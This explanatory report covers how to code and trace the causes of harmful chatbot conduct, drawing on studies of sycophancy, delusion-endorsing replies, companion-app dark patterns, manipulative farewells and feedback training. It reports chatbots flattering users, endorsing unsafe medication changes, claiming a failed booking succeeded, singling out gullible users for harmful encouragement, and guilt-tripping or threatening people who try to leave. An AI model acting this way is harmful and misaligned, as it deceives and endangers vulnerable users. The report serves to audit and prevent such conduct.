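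| Chatbot's message | Average share of chatbot messages | Model's labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents what it can do | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
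| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for sentience looks fairly reliable, but the 37.5% for grand significance looks doubtful. The confirmation rates are rough because there were so few test messages, but if people would reject two in three of the model's labels for grand significance, the true share is far lower. The human coders also agreed poorly on this code, with a kappa of 0.167, so the definition may be as much at fault as the model.

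The overall figure for sycophancy, more than 80% of chatbot messages, needs similar care. Moore and colleagues give it as more than 70% in a chart caption, and both figures include messages that only restate what the user wrote, which a good listener also does. The 65% figure for praise and encouragement is better supported, though it includes ordinary reassurance.

Claims of sentience appeared in all but one of the logs, and every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in it at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

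These themes were also associated with longer conversations. The researchers compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, with and without a given code, and estimated how many messages remained. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, and more than 50% longer after a claim of sentience. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached may also have talked for longer and drawn more affection from it, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

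For suicidal and violent thoughts, two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusion with the figure for discouragement.)

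The researchers did not check all the chatbot's replies by hand in the same way. In the test sample, people confirmed only three of the ten messages the model had labelled as facilitating self-harm, and three of ten for violence. The cases also come from very few people, since only three users sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones. Some of the replies were clearly dangerous. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her before taking revenge. But "a third" is a weak estimate of how often chatbots encourage violence, even among users like these.

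Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. Sycophancy and delusional content continued with GPT-5, but there was too little data to compare the two. Moore and colleagues warn against using their codes to decide whether a conversation is delusional, because several describe things that also occur in harmless chats. The study had no comparison group of users who came to no harm, so it can't show which codes distinguish the harmful conversations.

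### Dark patterns as a second source of labels

Because the codebook was drawn from 19 people's delusions, it misses other kinds of conduct, such as pressure to buy an upgrade. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) starts instead from the literature on website and app design. A dark pattern is a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine a person's autonomy or well-being. The researchers, who wrote the paper for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, filtered published lists of such patterns and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots, in five areas.

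| Area | Example | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Meta AI promises to keep a secret, although company staff may have access to chats | Log and privacy terms |
| Misleading information | A break reminder gives "keep chatting" a prominent button and has no clear way out | Screens |
| Autonomy and engagement | Replika, a companion app, rewards users for logging in every day | Screens |
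| False social and emotional connection | A companion implies that the user is neglecting it by leaving | Log |
| Monetisation | Replika sends a blurred "romantic" picture that only paying users can open | Log, screens and prices |

The two lists overlap in places. For example, a false promise of secrecy also fits Moore and colleagues' code for misrepresented abilities, which includes commitments to keep information private. But much of what Joshi and colleagues describe is in buttons, default settings and price plans rather than in the messages, so coding logs alone would miss it. Luria told 404 Media in *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* that most of the patterns are small parts of each interaction but add up, which is another reason to look at the product as a whole.

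Joshi and colleagues regard a few patterns as wrong in any setting, including playing on the user's emotions, targeting people when they are vulnerable and adding purchases without consent. Whether other patterns are wrong depends on context. Follow-up questions can help someone plan a kitchen or keep them talking longer than they meant to, and some users want a companion chatbot that pretends to have watched a film. Context-dependent patterns can still go in a codebook, but each entry has to include what makes the pattern a fault, such as the user having no way to switch it off.

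The taxonomy is more useful for ideas than for ready-made labels. Its examples, some of them hypothetical, illustrate the patterns but don't show how common they are. The researchers didn't test whether two people would apply the patterns alike, and in places they probably wouldn't. For example, when the researchers asked ChatGPT about laboratory results, it offered to interpret the report if the user shared it, and advised against including a name or ID number. The researchers classify this as "safety blackmail", a request for extra information that takes advantage of someone's anxiety, but another reader could easily see it as a useful offer with a sensible privacy warning. The taxonomy also uses "coercion" more narrowly than this report does, to mean forcing users to hand over data or complete a task to gain access.

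In an interview with Karpas (2026) for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Luria described dark patterns as interactions that nudge the user in a direction that "prioritizes company interest". Under this definition, bad advice about a tight chest would not count as a dark pattern, because the company gains nothing from it. A codebook for harmful conduct therefore needs labels for unsafe advice whether or not anyone profits from it.

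### Coding a ten-turn conversation

Suppose two coders, Ruth and Sam, apply a short codebook to another invented conversation between the health coach and the woman who takes blood pressure tablets.

| Turn | Content | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, user | She is tired and wants to skip today's walk | None |
| 2, coach | A day off is fine, though it had been looking forward to the walk | False claim of feeling |
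| 3, user | She has felt light-headed on standing since her doctor raised her dose | Possible danger sign |
| 4, coach | That sounds unpleasant, and a good night's sleep usually helps | Fails to respond to danger sign |
| 5, user | She wonders about halving the tablets until the weekend | Asks about changing treatment |
| 6, coach | She knows her own body, and half a dose for a few days should be fine | Supports unsupervised change of medicine; sycophancy |
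| 7, user | Her daughter thinks she should ring the surgery | Mentions outside help |
| 8, coach | Her daughter is a worrier, and she could wait until she has something definite to report | Delays medical care; disputed: advises concealment |
| 9, user | She will leave it for now, and she has to go | Wants to leave |
| 10, coach | Before she goes, she has walked 19 days running, and ten minutes would save her streak | Encourages exercise despite danger sign; disputed: pressure to stay active |

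In turn 8, Ruth marks concealment because the doctor will not hear about the dizziness or the halved dose. Sam objects that the coach never told the woman to hide anything. They decide that concealment applies only when the coach advises someone to withhold information from a particular person, and that advice to wait belongs under delayed care, so Ruth drops the label. The reply is still as dangerous, but the concealment label now describes the behaviour that recurred in the Wan, Raine and Emma complaints.

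Turn 10 is harder to label. Sam thinks the message is ordinary encouragement, since the streak is real and ten minutes is a modest request. Ruth points out that the woman had already said she was leaving, and that the coach used the fear of losing something to change her mind, which resembles the farewell tactics that De Freitas, a Harvard researcher, describes to Karpas. They agree to apply the label to any new inducement to stay after the user has said she is leaving, unless it concerns her immediate safety, and to grade this one as mild. The rule will catch some harmless remarks, but coders won't have to guess whether the user minded.

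The more serious fault in turn 10 is that the coach sends a light-headed woman out for a walk. A coder who saw only turns 7 to 10, the same amount of context Moore and colleagues gave their model, would not know about the light-headedness in turn 3. Ruth and Sam find the fault because they read from the beginning.

### Where the boundaries are hard to draw

Role play is the clearest case of the same words meaning different things in different settings. Moore and colleagues exclude fiction from their codes for violence and delusion. They also exclude sexual role play from the delusion codes, unless someone explicitly endorses a delusion, such as that the chatbot is sentient. But their codes for romantic interest include role play between user and chatbot. A user may also agree to role play at first and later stop seeing it as fiction. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot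 and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Coders should therefore stop treating a conversation as fiction once the user stops doing so, for example when the user asks outside the story whether the character is safe.

Harm reduction means helping someone lower a risk they are going to take anyway. If the woman says she will be drinking at a wedding despite her tablets, advice to eat first, drink slowly and ask a pharmacist about the combination does not encourage her to drink. Moore and colleagues exclude such replies from their code for facilitating self-harm. They also exclude a message telling a user that he is legally free to stop his medication unless a court has ordered it. They reason that this is not clearly harmful without more context. That is defensible for a code about self-harm, but a deployer that relied on this code alone could overlook the kind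 of advice alleged in the Wan case, where a gradual schedule might pass for harm reduction because it looks safer than stopping at once. A codebook could treat any specific plan for changing prescribed medicine as unsafe advice unless the prescriber is involved.

Blunt advice can be sound. If the coach tells the woman that her blood pressure is dangerously high and that skipping tablets could cause a stroke, the warning may frighten her, but it gives her a real reason to act. The label for shame or fear should apply when the reply attacks her or exaggerates the danger, not merely when the facts are unwelcome. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model answer for someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The answer tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this and acknowledges that he is frightened.

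Two careful codebooks could score another of OpenAI's model answers differently. In it, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers chatbots to people that it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me" and then encourages human company. Moore and colleagues count emotions that a chatbot attributes to itself as a claim of sentience, so a strict coder might flag a reply that OpenAI presents as good practice. Other coders would treat "glad" as politeness. The codebook needs an explicit rule for such phrases, because they are common enough to change the totals.

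A codebook's writers have to decide how to label beliefs and conduct that cultures judge differently. Moore and colleagues do not count common religious beliefs or astrology as delusions, even if they are false, but they do count spanking a child as violence, although some cultures accept it. The two rules are compatible if the first protects ordinary belief and the second protects someone who could be hurt. Both still reflect the researchers' judgement, and people elsewhere might draw the lines differently. A company that operates in several countries should use coders who know each language and culture, and calculate agreement separately for each group, because a single average could hide a label that coders apply consistently in English but not in Hindi.

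Trained clinicians disagree too. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and says that they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. The company's own figure is raw agreement, so it can't be compared directly with a kappa. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies. If each approves half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to about 0.19. OpenAI doesn't publish the approval rates needed to calculate kappa. It also doesn't break agreement down by country, although its clinicians belong to a network whose members have practised in 60 countries.

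Clinicians sometimes disagree about how to code a conversation because a rule is loosely worded, and a clearer rule will reduce that disagreement. They may also disagree about what the chatbot should do, for instance whether it should keep talking to a distressed person after giving a crisis number. Deciding these cases by majority vote hides the disagreement. Recording them as disputed and reporting results with and without them is more honest, and it stops a company from improving its figures simply by choosing clinicians who agree with it.

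## Finding the cause in training, design or use

Several things could have led the invented health coach to tell a woman that half a dose of her blood pressure tablets should be fine. The model might have learned to agree with people, the deployer might have told it to keep users happy, or the long conversation might have weakened its caution. The model might also have been wrong about the medicine. These causes need different remedies. A gap in medical knowledge calls for better medical data rather than a new system prompt, but that data won't stop a companion app from pleading with users to stay.

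Investigators can rarely identify the cause from a log alone. But each cause tends to leave some evidence, and someone with access to the system can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and rerunning the conversation.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Preference training can turn a small bias in the ratings into a strong tendency in the model. For example, raters comparing two replies to the woman's question about halving her tablets might choose the one that agrees with her over the one that corrects her 55 times in 100. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training can amplify a bias like this.

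The developer first trains a reward model, which turns the raters' choices into a score for any reply. A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A 55% preference gives the agreeing reply a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the original model. In the idealised solution, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β stands for optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the developer pushes for high scores. If the original model agreed with the woman 30% of the time, the invented figures work out like this:

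| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 76% |

At the highest pressure, the chatbot agrees with her in 76% of replies, although raters preferred agreement only 55% of the time. A deployer can get a similar result without further training by generating several replies and showing the one that scores highest. If the deployer generates four replies and agreement always outscores correction, the woman sees a correction only when all four replies are corrections. The chance of agreement is then 1 − 0.7⁴, which is also 76%.

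Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even where corrections score better on average. The shift is smaller where the original model was already sure of the answer. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 10 would raise that to about 7%. Sycophancy from this source should therefore be most visible on questions where the original model was unsure. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and the chatbot's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop agreement rising during training. That would leave the original 30% rate of agreement unchanged.

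In a log, this cause shows up as an answer that follows the user's opinion. A reviewer can test for it by asking three versions of the question about the tablets: one in which the woman thinks half a dose is safe, one in which she thinks it is dangerous, and one in which she gives no opinion. If the medical content changes with her opinion, the cause is probably the model's tendency to agree with her rather than a lack of knowledge.

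### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

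Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, its other behavioural tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' view than to the testers' and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and gives the number of weekly users as 500 million.

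OpenAI's admission is credible because it embarrasses the company, but it is less conclusive about the role of the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report comparing the update with and without that signal. The timing shows fairly clearly that the update as a whole was at fault, but not how much each part contributed.

The episode also explains less about the court cases than people might assume from its fame. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the update was released, and Bowen Wan asked ChatGPT about reducing her epilepsy drug the following January, long after the rollback. The rollback returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which may also have been sycophantic.

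A fault introduced by a new model version appears in logs as a change in tone on one date among otherwise unrelated users. Deployers that rent a model may get no notice when it changes. They can detect changes by running a fixed set of conversations through each new version.

### Learning to target susceptible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. In each round, they collected new conversations, then trained the chatbot towards the replies the simulated users approved of and away from those they disapproved of.

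The chatbot learned to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In one set of conversations, it tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something destructive, such as using drugs again.

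The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would approve of such encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and to give everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the notes did not call anyone gullible, so other cues in the text were enough.

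Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful replies. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

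Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the instructions that determined what those users would approve. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's chatbot has learned it. The closest real event since then is the GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users and had an unwanted result. However, OpenAI described a general shift towards agreement and did not report that the model singled out particular users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that training on human feedback may reward manipulation. It also cites studies in which models became more persuasive after training on whether they had convinced the user.

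*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses simulated engagement as a source of reward. Its ethics statement says the method is meant to improve long-term satisfaction, but that others could use simulated rewards to optimise for addictive behaviour.

Random samples are a weak way to look for targeting. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sample of 100 will include two of them on average, and about 13% of such samples will include none. A better test keeps the user's message the same and changes the saved notes, for example replacing "relies on the coach for every decision" with "checks advice with her doctor". A gentler tone for an anxious user may be good practice, but it is a fault if the chatbot tells only the dependent user that half a dose is fine.

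### Training for warmth

A friendly manner can reduce accuracy even when nobody is collecting ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies and told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

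The researchers then gave the original and warm versions the same questions, 500 from each of three tests and 125 from a fourth on conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test, and the warm versions got more wrong on all four.

| Test | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
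| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise for plain questions is 7.43 points, which is the safer figure to quote. The rise grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a sad user said he thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected him, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

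Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after allowing for length. These checks make it likely that warmth itself was responsible, though the warm and cold texts may have differed in other ways.

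Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Most deployers can change that prompt far more easily than they can retrain a model, so it is the obvious thing to vary first. The sign of this effect is that the chatbot gets a fact right for a neutral user but softens or abandons it for a sad one. The size of the effect in a deployed coach is uncertain, because all the questions had clear answers and commercial developers may train for warmth more carefully.

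### Long conversations, memory and personas

When the Raine family sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can be weaker in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says this may happen because parts of the model's safety training degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly gives a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be before it does.

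One possible reason is that the deployer's instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of chatting with itself. The explanation given in that work was that the model paid less attention to its system prompt as the text grew. A line telling the coach to refer every chest complaint to a doctor might therefore work on the first day and fail on a later one, even though nobody has edited it.

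In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for drift away from the assistant's usual manner. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers computed as each reply is written. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction along which they could measure how close a reply was to the assistant's usual manner. They ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users worked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

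The length of a conversation may matter less than what the user writes late in it. In the data from Lu and colleagues, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on their scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A message from a frightened user could therefore shift the model's replies as early as the second turn, and long conversations may go wrong partly because people confide more as they go on. A reviewer can test whether the earlier conversation mattered by sending the late message in a new chat. If the bad reply disappears, the earlier conversation contributed to it.

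Drift from a model's usual manner does not always cause harm. Models that drifted further gave more harmful replies, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the usual assistant role, yet the demon was more harmful. Playing a character therefore does not in itself make a companion chatbot dangerous, and a deployer should test each character.

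Some case studies give more direct evidence. In one, a user came to believe he was uncovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that his family was worried. The model Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The researchers then replayed his messages while preventing Qwen's activations from moving too far from the assistant's normal range. Qwen answered more cautiously and stopped reinforcing the delusion, which suggests that the drift in its activations helped cause the bad reply. However, the evidence comes from a few conversations with older open models. A deployer that rents a model also usually can't alter its activations.

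*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding, but their conversations were much shorter. In *ContextEcho*, condensing the earlier text did not reliably reset the model, but inserting a single "anchor" largely restored its normal manner, which is mostly identity and tone. A deployer would still have to check whether an anchor also restores safe advice.

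Memory can carry a bad pattern into a new chat, for example if the coach has saved a note that the woman likes reassurance. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it generally does. Memory can also protect people, since a chatbot with no record of yesterday's suicidal message may treat today's request as routine. A reviewer should run the same message with all the notes, without them, and with one note removed at a time.

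### Commercial choices

Companion apps make money when people stay attached to them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward, sometimes with unwanted sexual advances. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. This is coercion, so the 2024 view that AI coercion was largely hypothetical looks out of date.

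Chen and Hiniker conclude that the products are designed to retain users. Their excerpts are good evidence of what the companions wrote, but they are weaker support for this explanation. A model trained on romantic fiction could write a suicide threat in a break-up scene without any instruction from the company. Chen and Hiniker also recruited mainly from online forums and from people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common the behaviour is.

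Some features do point to a deliberate choice. Chen and Hiniker describe Nika AI, an app whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. A fixed threshold like that is almost certainly a rule somebody wrote. A deployer could also produce clinging farewells with one line in the system prompt, such as "never be the first to end a conversation". From outside, the result might look exactly like a habit learned in training, so an investigator needs to see the prompt to tell the two apart.

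Engagement targets can lead to manipulation less directly. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that people use for longer may select for manipulation without anyone asking for it. OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but its account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among the results it examines when it tries a new model on a small group of users. Both statements can be true if the company looks at usage without trying to increase it. To check whether this is so, an outsider would have to see which results decided past releases, and especially what happened when longer use conflicted with a safety concern.

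Pleas to stay that appear at moments such as a goodbye, a cancellation or the end of a free trial suggest a commercial cause. The simplest test is to say goodbye to the same model with and without the deployer's system prompt and character description. If the pleading continues without them, the next step is to examine the model's training.

### When the user or plain error explains the reply

A user's earlier troubles, which OpenAI pointed to in the Raine case, may explain why one person came to harm when another who read the same words did not, but they don't explain why the chatbot wrote those words. A user's vulnerability can also affect what a chatbot writes. Emotional disclosures moved the models that Lu and colleagues tested away from their usual manner, and sadness widened the accuracy gap in the warmth study. A company that sells a chatbot as a wellness coach should expect some of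 its users to be sad.

Some users ask for agreement. One might tell a coaching chatbot to stop lecturing and take her side, or set up a companion that adores her. A model trained to follow instructions will tend to comply, and people may like the result. In Anthropic's research, users gave higher approval ratings to disempowering chats. The request is a real cause of the reply, but a user who asks for a supportive tone hasn't agreed to receive false medical information. A reviewer can remove the request and check whether the reply becomes more accurate.

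Plain error is the explanation that reviewers looking for manipulation are most likely to miss. The models in the warmth study got up to 35% of answers wrong before they were made friendlier. Shapira and colleagues exclude such failures from their definition of sycophancy, because the model would make the same mistake if the user had expressed no opinion. If the coach approves half a dose for a neutral user, a worried user and a pharmacist, it probably lacks accurate information about the medicine. Error and sycophancy can also both contribute to one reply, since errors increased in the original models as well as the warm ones when users stated a false belief.

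Replies vary from run to run, so one rerun proves very little. If the dangerous advice appears in 20 of 50 runs with the system prompt and 5 of 50 without it, the prompt is probably responsible for much of the problem. A difference between 2 of 5 runs and 1 of 5 could easily be luck. Changing one thing at a time can also miss a combined effect, so the full set of changes also needs testing together. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, for example, had each looked beneficial on their own.

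| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Comparison that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer follows the user's opinion | Preference training that rewards agreement | Ask with the opinion, with its opposite and with none |
| Many unrelated users get more flattery from one date | A new model version or system prompt | Run saved conversations through the old and new versions |
| Only dependent or trusting users get the harmful advice | Training on user feedback | Keep the message and swap the user's saved notes |
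| Facts soften when the user is sad | Warmth training or a friendly system prompt | Add and remove the sad sentence, then the friendly instructions |
| Good replies early on, bad ones later | Drift in a long conversation | Send the late message in a new chat |
| The chatbot overlooks a fact the user gave much earlier | The software cut the oldest turns | Put the missing fact back |
| A new chat starts with the old bias | Memory | Remove the saved notes one at a time |
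| The chatbot pleads or offers something new at a goodbye | System prompt, companion character or engagement target | Say goodbye with and without the prompt and character, then check how the company chose the version |
| The reply takes the user's side after a request to do so | The user's own instruction | Remove the request and keep the question |
| Every kind of user gets the same wrong answer | A gap in the model's knowledge | Ask neutrally in several wordings and check against clinical guidance |

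## Checking whether the conduct changes what people believe and do

Rerunning a conversation can show why a chatbot wrote a reply, but not how the reply affected the reader. Suppose the invented health coach tells the woman with the blood pressure tablets that it will be heartbroken if she skips her walk. She may feel guilty and go, or she may skip it anyway. If the coach instead politely agrees that half a dose should be fine, she may take half a dose. The second reply is more likely to put her in hospital, but a coder would mark the first as manipulation and find nothing wrong with the tone of the second.

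### What a comparison group adds

Suppose the coach answers 100 goodbyes by reminding the user of a walking streak, and 40 of those users write back. Some of them might have written back anyway, if only to say thanks. If 35 of another 100 users write back after a plain goodbye, the reminder accounts for about five of the 40 replies. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

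The groups also have to be alike. If the coach mentions streaks only to people who have one, those people are likely to be its keenest users, who would probably have stayed longer anyway. Researchers avoid this by having a computer assign people to replies at random. Any large difference between the groups afterwards is then probably due to the reply. Three research programmes have tested chatbots this way, studying pleas to stay, sycophancy and persuasion towards a hidden goal.

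### Farewells on companion apps

Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher who studies farewell tactics, began with an audit in which his team collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. For each one, they exchanged four messages with a chatbot, wrote something like "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the replies into six tactics.

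The share of farewells that were manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, produced none.

Press reports give the overall share as either 37% or 43%, but 37% is better supported. The current version of the paper gives an average of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The 43% figure probably comes from an earlier draft, since one passage in the current text still gives the share as "nearly half". Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announce talks by De Freitas in April and August, both give it as "over one-third".

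The team tested whether the tactics work in preregistered experiments, meaning that they planned their analysis before collecting the data. In the main experiment, 1,161 paid participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a ready-made goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, chosen at random, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

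| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative farewells in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect: Jessie needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond: Jessie wants an answer first | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out: Jessie has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
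| Restraint: Jessie grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |

(The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% of manipulative farewells, and the team left it out of the experiment. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages sent, is correct, but the baseline was close to zero. With the most effective tactic, the average participant sent about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. That is a small effect on one person on one evening, though it could add up for someone who says goodbye every night.

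Curiosity helped explain why participants stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger helped explain why they wrote more after the other tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight in the evening. These explanations are less secure than the finding that the tactics work, because participants rated their feelings only after the chat ended, and some may have become angry because it dragged on. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would still count someone arguing with Jessie about leaving as an engaged user.

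In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a plain farewell, 74 after restraint and 70 after emotional neglect. After the fear-of-missing-out message it was 43, which was not significantly different from the plain farewell. That message was the tactic that kept people longest, and it did not make them more likely to want to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the plain farewell. A deployer that waits for complaints or cancellations will therefore probably learn about restraint but miss the more effective fear-of-missing-out tactic.

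HBS AI Institute adds that people are less likely to stay in the chat out of curiosity when they sense an intent to manipulate them. This does not show whether a warning would have the same effect.

### Agreement during a quarrel

A chatbot that takes the user's side applies no visible pressure. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how taking the user's side affects people in the middle of a dispute.

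The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was 0% by design. That makes the comparison with people lopsided, but 51% is still high. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the researchers report that models endorsed the user's action "48% more" than people did. They seem to mean percentage points, or about 87% against 39%, because their chart shows the figure as a difference from a human rate of 39%. These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, and a typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 885 of the 3,000 general requests.

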